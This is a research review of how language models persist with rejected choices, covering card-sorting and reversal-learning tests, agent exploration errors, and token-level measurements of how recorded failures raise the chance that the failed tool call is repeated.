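The overall score is the average across rules, where a completed rule scores 5 divided by the number of guesses it took and an unfinished rule scores zero. Haznitrama and colleagues first compared the models with a benchmark of 0.714 for the easy version, which they calculated by assuming a competent person makes two wrong guesses per rule. Eight of the ten models beat this benchmark on text. They also tested 11 people, who scored 0.815 on easy text when they had to remember their earlier moves and 0.859 when the screen showed them. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because a model always has its earlier moves in its context. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.848.

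These differences are too small to rank models against people, especially with so few participants. A player usually makes one error before discovering that the sorting rule has changed, so even a careful player often needs six guesses to get five correct matches, for a score of 0.83. The best models and the people both score close to that, so the test can do little to distinguish them.

The hard version also came in three forms: one without ambiguous cards, one where only the first card under a new rule was ambiguous, and one where all the later cards were. Comparing them could have shown whether models perseverate more when feedback is harder to interpret, but Haznitrama and colleagues do not report results for each form.

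Six weaker models also took the image versions of the test with notes supplied by the software. On every turn, the notes listed recent choices, the attributes each had matched and whether it was right. GLM-4.6V's score on the hard version rose from 0.06 to 0.41, but the average improvement across the six models narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The notes showed what a rejected choice had in common with the card, which a model told only "wrong" has to work out for itself. If the benefit is real, it would fit the explanation of why reasoning helps.

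### Why the studies seem to disagree

When the models answered directly, they did badly in both 2025 studies, which resolves most of the conflict between the two. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the same models went from failure to roughly human performance on the same kind of text when they reasoned first. But reasoning is not sufficient. Haznitrama and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-VL-235B built to reason before answering, and it still followed rejected rules about half the time on hard text.

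De Langis and colleagues argue that a model that reasons at length is not a fair comparison with people, who do the task quickly and without much deliberation. This depends on the version of the test. The people they describe are told to be fast and answer in about a second, but the standard clinical test is untimed, so patients can think for as long as they like. To predict what an agent will do, the relevant condition is the one that matches how the agent runs.

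With image input, models can also fail because they misread the cards. GPT-4o almost always counted the five cards in an image as six, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified every feature correctly and did only slightly worse with images than with text. In the 2026 tests, Grok 4.1 Fast's score fell from 0.84 on easy text to 0.11 on easy images, while people's scores barely changed when they could see their earlier moves. A model that misreads a card may take "wrong" as evidence against the right rule. It would then be a mistake to call its next error perseveration, because the error comes from misreading the card.

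Small changes in wording also affect scores. When Hao and colleagues removed a sentence from their instructions saying that the rule would never combine several attributes, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. Haznitrama and colleagues told models in the prompt that an error means either a mistake or a change of rule, and that they should keep the same attribute as long as it is right. Patients taking the standard test get no warning that the rule will change, so these models had an easier task in this respect.

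Greater capability probably also helps newer models do better, but these studies cannot show by how much. Haznitrama and colleagues did not run the card test with reasoning switched off, so their results cannot separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of reasoning. None of the three studies includes a model released in 2026.

Models that do well at card sorting may not do well at other kinds of switching. Across the ten models, scores on the hard text version correlated only weakly (r = 0.24, p = 0.50) with scores on a test of how well models cope when the task changes partway through a conversation. Ten models are too few to rule out a real link. But a model gives up very little when it sorts by shape instead of colour, whereas an agent that has worked on a plan for an hour has a transcript full of reasons for it. A model that passes the card test might still continue with such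 a plan after a user rejects it.

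## Reversal-learning tests: how far a loss changes the next choice

In card sorting the feedback is always right, so a single "wrong" can be enough to reject a rule. In practice feedback is often noisier, as when a good program fails a test because of a network fault or a bad one passes by luck. Reversal-learning tests can include such noise. A person, animal or model chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which usually wins. Later the odds swap without warning.

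Two probabilities summarise the response to this feedback. Win-stay is the probability of repeating a choice after a win, and lose-shift is the probability of changing it after a loss. A high lose-shift is not always good, because the better option sometimes loses too. Suppose the better option wins 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, so a loss is four times as likely from the worse option. Ignoring the chance of a swap between losses, someone who is 90% sure of having the better option should be about 69% sure after one loss and 36% sure after two in a row, so they have good reason to switch only after the second loss.

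### Sticking with the old winner or avoiding the old loser

Someone who keeps choosing the old winner after the rewards are swapped may be drawn to it because it used to win, which is perseveration, or may be avoiding the other option because it used to lose, which animal researchers call learned non-reward. With only two options, both tendencies produce the same choice. A coding agent's behavior could be just as ambiguous. If someone repairs a search tool that had been returning errors, the agent might keep using a slow workaround because the workaround succeeded or because the tool failed.

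*The rat's not for turning* describes tests that separate perseveration from learned non-reward by adding a new option after the swap. In the perseveration test, the old winner, which now loses, appears with a new option that wins. The old loser is absent, so avoiding it cannot cause errors. In the learned non-reward test, the old loser, which now wins, appears with a new option that loses.

Changes to the brain can affect one tendency without the other. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, did worse than healthy rats on the learned non-reward test but better on the perseveration test. Marmosets with depleted serotonin in the same area did badly on the perseveration test but normally on the other. In *Dissociable Effects of 5-HT2C Receptor Antagonism and Genetic Inactivation on Perseverance*, Nilsson, Somerville and Clifton (2013) trained mice to turn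 one way in a maze for food, then tested both tendencies. A drug that blocks one type of serotonin receptor had opposite effects on the two tests.

New options can skew the results, because an animal that likes novelty will do well on the perseveration test and badly on the other test. A later design for rats avoids this by using a third picture that is familiar from the start and wins half the time. After the swap, this picture appears with the old winner on a tenth of trials and with the old loser on another tenth. The seven rats made about as many errors of each kind, so ordinary reversal errors may well be a mixture of the two.

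Researchers often count errors soon after a reward reversal as perseveration and later ones as slow learning. *The rat's not for turning* cautions against this because both options are always available, so avoidance of the previously unrewarded option can also affect early choices.

Evidence also links perseveration to a weak response to losses. In *Dissociable and Paradoxical Roles of Rat Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex*, temporarily inactivating the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex made rats perseverate more and respond less to negative feedback. Inactivating the inner part reduced perseveration, with a trend toward more switching after a loss.

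### Three language models in a two-planet game

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 a reversal-learning test. The model plays a space explorer choosing between planets E and V, and each choice gains or loses 100 gold coins. The instructions explain that the better planet may change several times, and that even the better planet sometimes loses coins. On every trial, the prompt lists all earlier choices and results, and the model must answer with a single letter. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials under each of two schedules.

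The game has three states. In the first, choosing planet E wins 80% of the time and choosing planet V wins 20%. In the second, both win 50% of the time, and in the third, E wins 20% and V wins 80%. A state ends when the model has chosen the target planet on 7 of the last 10 trials, or after 16 trials, whichever comes first. The target is the better planet or, in the even state, the planet that was worse in the previous state. Under the fixed schedule, the three states repeat in order. Under the random schedule, either of the other two states is equally likely to come next.

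The human figures come from *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023), which used the same odds, switching rule and number of trials. The researchers kept only the 47 people who had at least 55% accuracy and returned for a second session five weeks later. The models were not filtered this way, so the comparison somewhat favors the humans.

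In the table, perseveration length is the number of trials in a row after a swap on which the player still chooses the old best planet. Regret is the expected number of coins lost by choosing the worse planet, added up over the trials after a swap.

| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration length | Regret | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.04 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
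| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.04 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.21 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.21 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People | – | 0.50 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins. They differed from people mainly in how rarely they switched after a loss, and this explains much of their persistence. After a swap, the old best planet loses 80% of the time, so a player who never leaves after a win will leave that planet on any given trial with probability 0.8 × lose-shift (the chance of switching after a loss). This predicts an average stay of about 2.5 trials for people and 5.3 for Gemini on the fixed schedule, not far from the observed 2.9 and 7.2.

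DeepSeek did very badly on the fixed schedule. Each choice of the worse planet forgoes 60 coins on average, so a regret of 812 means about 13 or 14 wrong choices in a state that lasts at most 16 trials. It won 84 times, while choosing at random would win about 125. But Wang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek was slow to learn the better planet before a swap. A player that never settled on the better planet cannot perseverate on it, as was also true of some models in card sorting. DeepSeek may just have tended to repeat its last choice, whichever planet that was.

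Gemini switched after a loss less than half as often as people did, yet on the random schedule it won almost as often and had slightly lower regret. Many losses in this game are due to chance, and people may have switched too readily. A low lose-shift rate alone therefore doesn't prove a fault.

On the random schedule, all three models perseverated longer but won more and had less regret. Wang and colleagues interpret this as stronger commitment under unpredictability, which total winnings would hide. The scoring method is a simpler explanation for at least part of the longer perseveration. On the fixed schedule, the better planet always alternates. On the random schedule, it is the same planet as last time in a quarter of cases, with an even state in between. Staying with that planet is then correct, but the published definition still counts it as perseveration. The count can also continue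 past the end of a state, as it must have done for DeepSeek's averages to exceed 16 trials.

Both features could lengthen the measured perseveration without any change in the models' behaviour, and the occasional return of the same planet would also make persistence more rewarding. Lose-shift changed by only about 0.03 or less between schedules. Total wins are still a poor measure of flexibility, since Gemini and people won about equally often but responded very differently to a loss.

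### A model of learning from wins and losses

To look for causes, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning model to the choices. It gives each option a value Q, which starts at zero and changes only when the player chooses that option:

new Q = Q + η × (r − Q)

Here r is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves toward the latest result, and the model has separate rates for wins and losses. A softmax rule then turns the two values into a probability of choosing the old option:

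P(old) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (Q_old − Q_other)))

The larger β is, the more consistently the player chooses the option with the higher value. If β is close to zero, the choice is nearly random.

Suppose the old option has a value of 0.6 and the other option has a value of 0. DeepSeek's loss-learning rate on the fixed schedule is 0.026, so one loss lowers the old option's value to 0.6 + 0.026 × (−1 − 0.6), or about 0.558. After n losses in a row the value is −1 + 1.6 × 0.974^n, which first falls below zero at the 18th loss. With the human rate of 0.755, a single loss lowers the value from 0.6 to about −0.61, well below that of the other option.

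The table repeats this calculation for each player, using the estimates from the fixed schedule for the models.

| Player | Loss-learning rate | β | Losses until the other option is at least as good | P(old) before any loss | P(old) after one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.026 | 3.3 | 18 | 88% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.117 | 5.9 | 4 | 97% | 92% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.260 | 7.4 | 2 | 99% | 80% |
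| People | 0.755 | 1.3 | 1 | 69% | 31% |

The estimates suggest that DeepSeek and Gemini persist for different reasons. DeepSeek's value for the old option hardly changes after a loss. Gemini's falls substantially, and Gemini learns about as fast from losses as from wins. But its high β turns even a small remaining advantage for the old option into a strong preference. If the estimates are right, making losses more prominent should help DeepSeek more than Gemini.

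They are also weak evidence against learned non-reward as the cause of DeepSeek's persistence. A player that barely learns from losses should not have learned to avoid the planet that lost before the swap, so the persistence is more likely to involve the planet DeepSeek keeps choosing. Adding a third planet after the swap would test this directly, but Wang and colleagues used only two.

Wang and colleagues fitted a second version in which a win for one planet also counts partly as a loss for the other, and a loss counts partly as a win. The parameter κ, which sets the strength of this effect, was 0.88 for GPT-5.2 on the fixed schedule and 0.40 for people. They suggest that a high κ slows a change of mind because the player has to undo both its preference for one option and its rejection of the other. This doesn't obviously follow from the equations, since a loss also moves both values back.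 With κ at its maximum of 1, the two values are mirror images and cross after as many losses as in the example above. Until then, the wider gap between them makes the player choose more consistently, much as a higher β would. For DeepSeek, the second version gives almost the same result as the first, 19 losses instead of 18 from the same starting values.

The figure of 18 losses is very imprecise because the standard deviation of DeepSeek's loss-learning rate, 0.030, is larger than the estimate. A rate of 0.056 would reduce the number of losses to nine. DeepSeek's other parameters changed greatly between schedules, with its win-learning rate falling from 0.42 on the fixed schedule to 0.14 on the random one and β rising from 3.3 to 7.5.

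Wang and colleagues warn against treating these parameters as "literal psychological constants". If a player notices that the odds have swapped and changes its mind at once, the learning model can only represent this as a high learning rate. The parameters are not very stable in people either. Schaaf and colleagues cite an earlier study of reversal learning in which the correlation between learning rates from two sessions ranged from 0.16 to 0.59, depending on the estimation method.

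### What one-letter answers leave out

The models in the planet game could not write any reasoning before they answered. In card sorting, reasoning took some models from almost complete failure to roughly human performance, so the planet game results may not apply to an agent that reasons before each action.

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without written thinking on a harder game, with four options whose payoffs drift over 300 rounds. Without thinking, the models quickly fell behind people. With thinking, their total losses came close to the human level in some conditions, but they were still less effective than people at seeking out options they were uncertain about. This matters after a reversal, because a player has to retry an abandoned option to discover that it has improved. The models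 were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Models that give short answers can still change their choices quickly when the feedback is reliable. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), people and models learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. A correct answer always earned money and a wrong one never did. Then, without warning, the correct answers to all four words reversed at once. A player who works this out from the first error can answer the next word correctly without having seen it under the new rule, whereas a player who learns each word separately will make a new error on each.

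In some sessions, models went from almost no correct answers on the first trial after the reversal to about 80% on the next, compared with over 90% for people. Zeng and Wang selected these sessions by accuracy on that second trial, which partly explains the percentages. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. They were less common in models than in people, and among open models they became more common with size (r = 0.83). Slow learning from losses is therefore not a fixed property of language models, even when they answer in one word.

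A model can also predict human choices well without adapting as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including a reversal task. When Centaur played a reversal game itself, it moved away from the losing option only weakly on average, and in some of its 32 runs it did not adapt at all. People repeat their choices most of the time in this task, so a rule that predicts repetition can do reasonably well. The few trials after a swap have little effect on its overall accuracy.

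### When more feedback lowers performance

Each result in the planet game carries some information about the next choice, but feedback in longer tasks may not. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steer a figure through a grid to a goal. The researchers first gave the models a plain description of the task and the current position, then added an instruction to reason and several kinds of feedback in turn. The table gives the percentage of 100 attempts that reached the goal on an open 16-by-16 grid. Random moves succeeded 11% of the time.

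| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Task and current position | 98% | 100% |
| + instruction to reason | 94% | 97% |
| + last move and its effect | 64% | 82% |
| + reward for the last move | 63% | 89% |
| + total reward so far | 79% | 99% |
| + the model's summary of its own strategy | 0% | 69% |

The decline was not steady, and on a smaller grid Qwen did better with everything included (88%) than with the plain description (80%). Llama did worst when Yang, Leitner and Burke added only the strategy summary to the plain description, never reaching the goal on any of the three grids. However, this prompt also required the model to write a new summary with every move, which may have caused some of the harm.

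These failures are weak evidence of perseveration. Attempts that never reached the goal earned no reward, so the reward feedback before the first success was a series of zeros, which did not identify any particular move as wrong. The description of the last move was accurate but did not include what to do instead. The study does show that adding true information to the context can make a small model act worse, even on a task it could do without that information.

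### Scoring errors from actions alone

Reversal tests require a designer who knows which option is better. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for a setting where many routes may be reasonable. An agent moves around a partly visible grid, looking for tasks that it must complete in a certain order. It explores by going to squares it has not visited, and exploits what it already knows by returning to a task that is now ready.

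The situation determines which of these the agent should do:

- If no known task is ready, it has to explore.
- If the final task is ready, it has to go there.
- If another task is ready and there is nowhere new to visit, it has to return to that task.
- If another task is ready and there are also unvisited squares, either is acceptable.

A step counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful square. This rule misses an agent that wanders between two useful squares, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", calculated over the steps since the agent last completed a task or entered a new square. The score goes up when the agent closes a loop through squares it already knows, uses the same connection between squares more than twice, or visits the same square more than twice. If an agent moves from one square to the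 next, back, and then forward again, the third move raises the score and counts as an error.

The score records no error when an agent moves north three times into new squares, whereas a simple count of identical actions would. An agent that goes in circles gets a worse score even if it never makes the same move twice in a row.

Across 13 models, exploration errors accounted for almost all the variation in success (R² = 0.947, using the logarithm of the error), while exploitation errors accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). This is partly due to the task's design, because an agent cannot complete tasks it has not found. Park and colleagues also caution that the error rates depend on the route each agent takes, so they are better for describing behaviour than for ranking models.

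The score does not distinguish an agent that keeps trying a failed route from one that has lost track of where it has been. One experiment suggests that losing track was a large part of the problem. The harness gave agents an organised record of the map and the tasks found so far, which they had already received piece by piece. With this record, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 52% to 89%, and GPT-4.1's from 63% to 93%.

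## Token-level measurement: what a recorded failure does to the next action

Card-sorting and reversal tests count a model's choices. With an open model, researchers can also read the probability it gives to any action, including actions it does not take. Gumaan used these probabilities to measure how a failure record affects six small models. Recording a failed call and its error message made the same call more likely, though the record is meant to make it less likely. A follow-up study with games suggests that this happens mainly with mistakes the model was unlikely to make by itself.

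### Corrective gain

The measure is called corrective gain, G. It compares the log-probability of the failed action before the attempt and after the harness has recorded the failure:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here C is the context before the attempt, a is the failed action and o is the error message. G is positive if the record made the failed action less likely, as intended, and negative if it made repetition more likely.

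The probability of a whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the action's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A rise of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and a rise of 10 nats multiplies it by about 22,000.

Suppose the badly formatted calendar call has a log-probability of −14 before the attempt (about one in 1.2 million) and −4 after the failure record (about 1.8%). Then G = −14 − (−4) = −10. The call has become about 22,000 times more likely, but the model would still rarely write it, so a large negative gain does not by itself mean that an agent will repeat the action.

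The record does two things at once. It puts the exact text of the failed call into the context, and it marks that call as a failure. To separate these effects, Gumaan also scored the call after a neutral message, "Call recorded.", which does not indicate whether the call worked:

copying term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral)) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, error)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral))

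The two terms sum to −G because the neutral condition cancels out. If the log-probability after the neutral message is −5 in the example, the copying term is +9 and the meaning term is +1. The meaning of the error message would then have raised the log-probability slightly when it should have lowered it. In a model that used errors well, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term.

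### Six models and two kinds of task

The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters and had been trained to follow instructions. Most of the tests used the simulated office. Gumaan took correct tool calls and broke each in one of eight ways, such as writing the date in words, calling `find_contacts` instead of `find_contact`, leaving out a required argument, or giving a person's name where the tool needed an email address.

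For the second task, program repair, Gumaan used only the three smallest models. Each failed action was a correct solution to a basic Python exercise, broken by one small edit such as a reversed comparison. The error message was whatever Python printed when the program failed its tests, so Gumaan did not choose its wording.

The software fed each string to the models and recorded the probabilities without having them generate any text, which removes chance from the results. Every model also received the same failed actions, so differences between models cannot come from one making harder mistakes than another. The drawback is that the transcript attributes a call to the model that it might never have made.

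The table gives the results for tool calls. The middle columns show the probability of the failed call relative to the correct call and two other wrong ones. The last column shows the share of cases in which a model that always picks the most probable next token would repeat the failed call exactly.

| Model | G per token (nats) | Probability among four, before | Probability among four, after | Exact repeats after the failure |
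|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −1.03 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

The average of −1.03 nats means the probability of each token in the failed call rose about 2.8-fold on average. (Gumaan calls this a change in odds, but a difference in log-probability is a ratio of probabilities.) Over a whole call, the gain averaged −17.4 nats, and it was negative in at least 90% of cases for every model. In program repair, the total gain was −73.6 nats because programs are much longer than tool calls, but the gain per token was again close to −1 nat.

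Exact repeats were much less uniform across models. Almost all came from the three SmolLM2 models, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B had none. Qwen3-0.6B had the most negative gain per token but still never repeated a call exactly, because its failed calls started from a very low probability.

Copying accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. The meaning term averaged 2.8 nats toward the failed action, perhaps because explaining an error usually requires naming the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the error output pushed the models away from the failed program, but only slightly, and the copying term was typically about 61 times as large.

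"Call recorded." could be read as mild approval, so Gumaan repeated the analysis with a message falsely saying that the call had succeeded. The copying term hardly changed in size. In five of the six models, the failed call was slightly more likely after a true error message than after the false report of success. The models appear to ignore the message entirely, although the comparison is imperfect because an agent also has no reason to repeat a call that succeeded.

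Gumaan concludes that the fault is in the harness, not in the models' understanding of error messages. The program-repair result offers some support for this. The tool-call result offers less, because a model that understood the error should have a clearly negative meaning term, and none of the six models did. The copying term made repetition more likely, and the meaning term was too weak for the error message to prevent it.

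### What made a difference

Gumaan then changed how the transcript recorded the failure and measured the effect on the same calls. The table shows averages for SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. For these two models, the standard record had raised the log-probability of the failed call by about 18.9 nats.

| Change to the standard record | Effect on the failed call (nats) |
|---|---|
| Error shortened to the name of its category | −0.3 |
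| Error expanded with the tool's format and a hint | −0.2 |
| "Do not repeat" instruction added | +0.1 |
| Error message also quotes the failed call | +0.7 |
| A different wrong call recorded as the failure | −13.7 |
| Failed call replaced by a short description of what went wrong | −16.4 |
| Failed call replaced by "[attempt 1 failed]" | −18.6 |

The first three effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The expanded error did not measurably reduce the chance of repetition, even though it named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the call in the error made repetition more likely, though nearly all of that effect came from SmolLM2-135M. Recording the failure twice or moving it earlier in the transcript also had measurable effects, which are relevant to whether the problem grows during a conversation.

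Across all six models, replacing the text of the failed call with a description removed 76% of the increase in that call's probability, and exact repeats fell to 2% or less. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit does not depend on good wording. But making the old call less likely does not mean that the model will write the correct one, and a bare note contains nothing to help it do so.

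### Does copying raise every similar string?

One objection is that copying might not change the model's choice between the failed call and the correct one. The two calls share most of their text, so if copying raises the probability of everything that resembles the context, both should become more likely.

The correct call became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call gained 17.4 nats, so the difference between them moved about 13 nats in favour of the failed call. The probabilities among four candidates show the same relative shift, because an equal rise for all four would have cancelled out. The exact repeats also show it, since they depend on which token ranks first.

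Any recorded failure might also make any plausible mistake more likely, so another test replaced the failed call in the transcript with a different wrong call. The log-probability of the call being scored was 13.7 nats lower than under the standard record. Both calls were altered versions of the same correct call and shared much of their text, so the exact string probably contributes more than 13.7 nats.

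### Mistakes the model was likely to make

A more serious limitation of the tool-call experiments is that, before the attempt, none of the six models would have written any of the failed calls under greedy decoding. A working agent usually takes actions because it had given them a high probability, so its failures are usually on likely actions.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested both kinds of mistake with eight small models playing Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The average gain was again negative for altered moves like those in the first study (−1.38 nats per token), but only four of the eight models showed a clear effect, and Llama-3.2-1B showed the reverse. For moves the models themselves ranked highly, the average gain was positive (+1.34).

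The next table groups all the failed moves by how likely the model was to make them before the attempt. The last three columns show how often the model would write the move if it always picked the most probable token.

| Probability before the attempt | G per token (nats) | Before the attempt | After the standard record | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | −2.62 | 0% | 22% | 0% |
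| Above 30% | +1.68 | 91% | 38% | 60% |

The standard record therefore introduced new mistakes, but it also reduced those the model would have made anyway, and by more than a description did. The remaining 38% repetition rate is still high for moves that the transcript has just marked as failures.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a move that starts with a high probability has more room to fall. Gumaan acknowledges this and compares different kinds of record instead. If a record shifted every move equally, a move that started 1 nat more likely than another would stay 1 nat more likely. After the standard record, the gap was only 0.18 nats, compared with 0.24 after a neutral message and 0.75 after a description without the move. Writing the move into the transcript seems to replace much of the model's original preference with a probability set by the move's presence in the text.

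Gumaan has not repeated this analysis on tool calls. If it holds there too, the rise from 0.06 to 0.54 shows how strongly a planted failure can affect a small model, but is much weaker evidence of how often an agent will repeat its own mistakes. The type of failure may also matter, since in the games illegal moves had a clearly negative gain, while legal moves that lost had a gain close to zero.

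### How models copy and suppress text

The best-known mechanism for copying is the induction head. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers can continue a repeated sequence. The first marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, the induction head, uses these marks to locate the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

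In the calendar case, once the model has written `list_events(date='` again, an induction head could match those characters to the failed call and raise the probability of "September", and then of "19" after "September". This copying works for any sequence, including random tokens, and does not depend on whether the earlier text was right.

A model needs this ability to reuse a file name or a person's name. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. In small models, disabling these heads greatly reduced that ability, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found such heads in Llama-3-8B, where about 3% of all heads scored at least 0.3 on a test of matching earlier text and some scored as high as 0.98.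 *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that removing heads one by one reduces a model's copying gradually, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it.

Researchers measured the tendency to repeat in language models before they studied it in agents. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence repeatedly. After one earlier copy, the model assigned more than 90% of the sentence's tokens a higher probability than it had the first time. Their probability rose with further copies until it reached a ceiling, so repeating the sentence made the model more likely to repeat it again.

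Xu and colleagues also found that this effect was stronger for sentences that were initially likely, whereas likely moves in Gumaan's games became less likely after appearing once. Training may partly explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues' model had only learned to predict text. Gumaan also tested successive training stages of one model, OLMo 2 1B. The failure record already backfired at the first stage, when the model had also only learned to predict text (G = −0.52). After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the gain was close to zero (−0.12) because the copying term went from positive to slightly negative.

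Models also have components that work against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such component, an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" because it is already in the text. The head responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the probability that the word comes next, which makes "war" more likely. This process explained about 77% of the head's effect on the model's output.

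*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that suppression develops later in training than copying, and identifies suppressing heads in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The balance between copying and suppression could determine whether a failed action becomes more or less likely. That would fit the result for Llama-3.2-1B, where just writing a move into the transcript made the move less likely. But Gumaan did not examine attention heads in any of the models, so the link between induction heads and failed calls is plausible but untested.

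Researchers also disagree more broadly about why models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetition in the training text with those based on copying circuits, such as induction heads. The two are compatible, because repeated word pairs in the training text affect whether induction heads form.

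### Why prohibitions are weak

A prohibition such as "do not use the word Paris" has to mention the word it forbids. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested how often such prohibitions backfire. Qwen2.5-7B, which is larger than any of Gumaan's models, answered 2,500 one-word questions, first normally and then with an instruction not to use the expected answer.

The instruction usually worked, but the model still used the forbidden word on 25% of the questions when it picked its most probable tokens. It failed more often when the word was already a likely answer. In sampled answers, it used the forbidden word 5% of the time when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and 44% of the time when that probability was 80% or above.

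Naming the word raised its probability in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes. More often, in 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the probability, but not by enough. In the remaining failures, the probability changed little.

Failures differed from successes only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, pushed harder toward the forbidden word when the instruction failed. Attention did not explain the difference, since the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

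Gumaan suggests that "do not repeat" fails because a prohibition has to name what it prohibits. That explanation does not quite fit the tool-call experiments, where the instruction referred to "a call that has already failed" without quoting the call. To follow the instruction, a model has to identify the failed call in the transcript and then lower the probability of generating it again. The small models may have failed at either step.

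### Evidence from larger models

Gumaan's measurements stop at 1.7 billion parameters because larger models did not fit on the available hardware. A line fitted to the six tool-call results reaches zero gain at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time shifts that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against treating it as a prediction.

Even the direction of the trend with model size is uncertain. Gumaan relies on comparisons within model families, but SmolLM2 is the only family in the tool-call experiments with more than one size. Its gain per token becomes less negative as size increases, from −1.21 to −0.71. In the games study, however, a version of Sokoban with a different prompt format showed the opposite trend for illegal moves. The gain was −2.08 nats for Qwen2.5-0.5B and −3.82 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, though the margins of error overlap. All these results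 come from one author, who also wrote the office tasks and their error messages.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on a larger model, using Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the model succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of its history. Harder tasks would produce this pattern even if the recorded failures did no harm, because they lead to both more failed actions and fewer successes.

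To control for difficulty, Wang and colleagues paused unfinished tasks and inserted invalid actions with their error messages, without changing the state of the simulated house or the number of actions left. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. The experiment shows that a failure record can hurt an 8-billion-parameter model's performance, but it measured success on the whole task, so it does not show that the model repeated the inserted actions.

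Errors in their history can also affect much larger models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals among their earlier answers. When models answered without reasoning first, more planted errors made their later answers less accurate, even in models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that did reason first were unaffected. Nothing in the conversation marked the planted totals as wrong, and each turn required a new number, so this is evidence that errors lead to more errors, not that models ignore correction.

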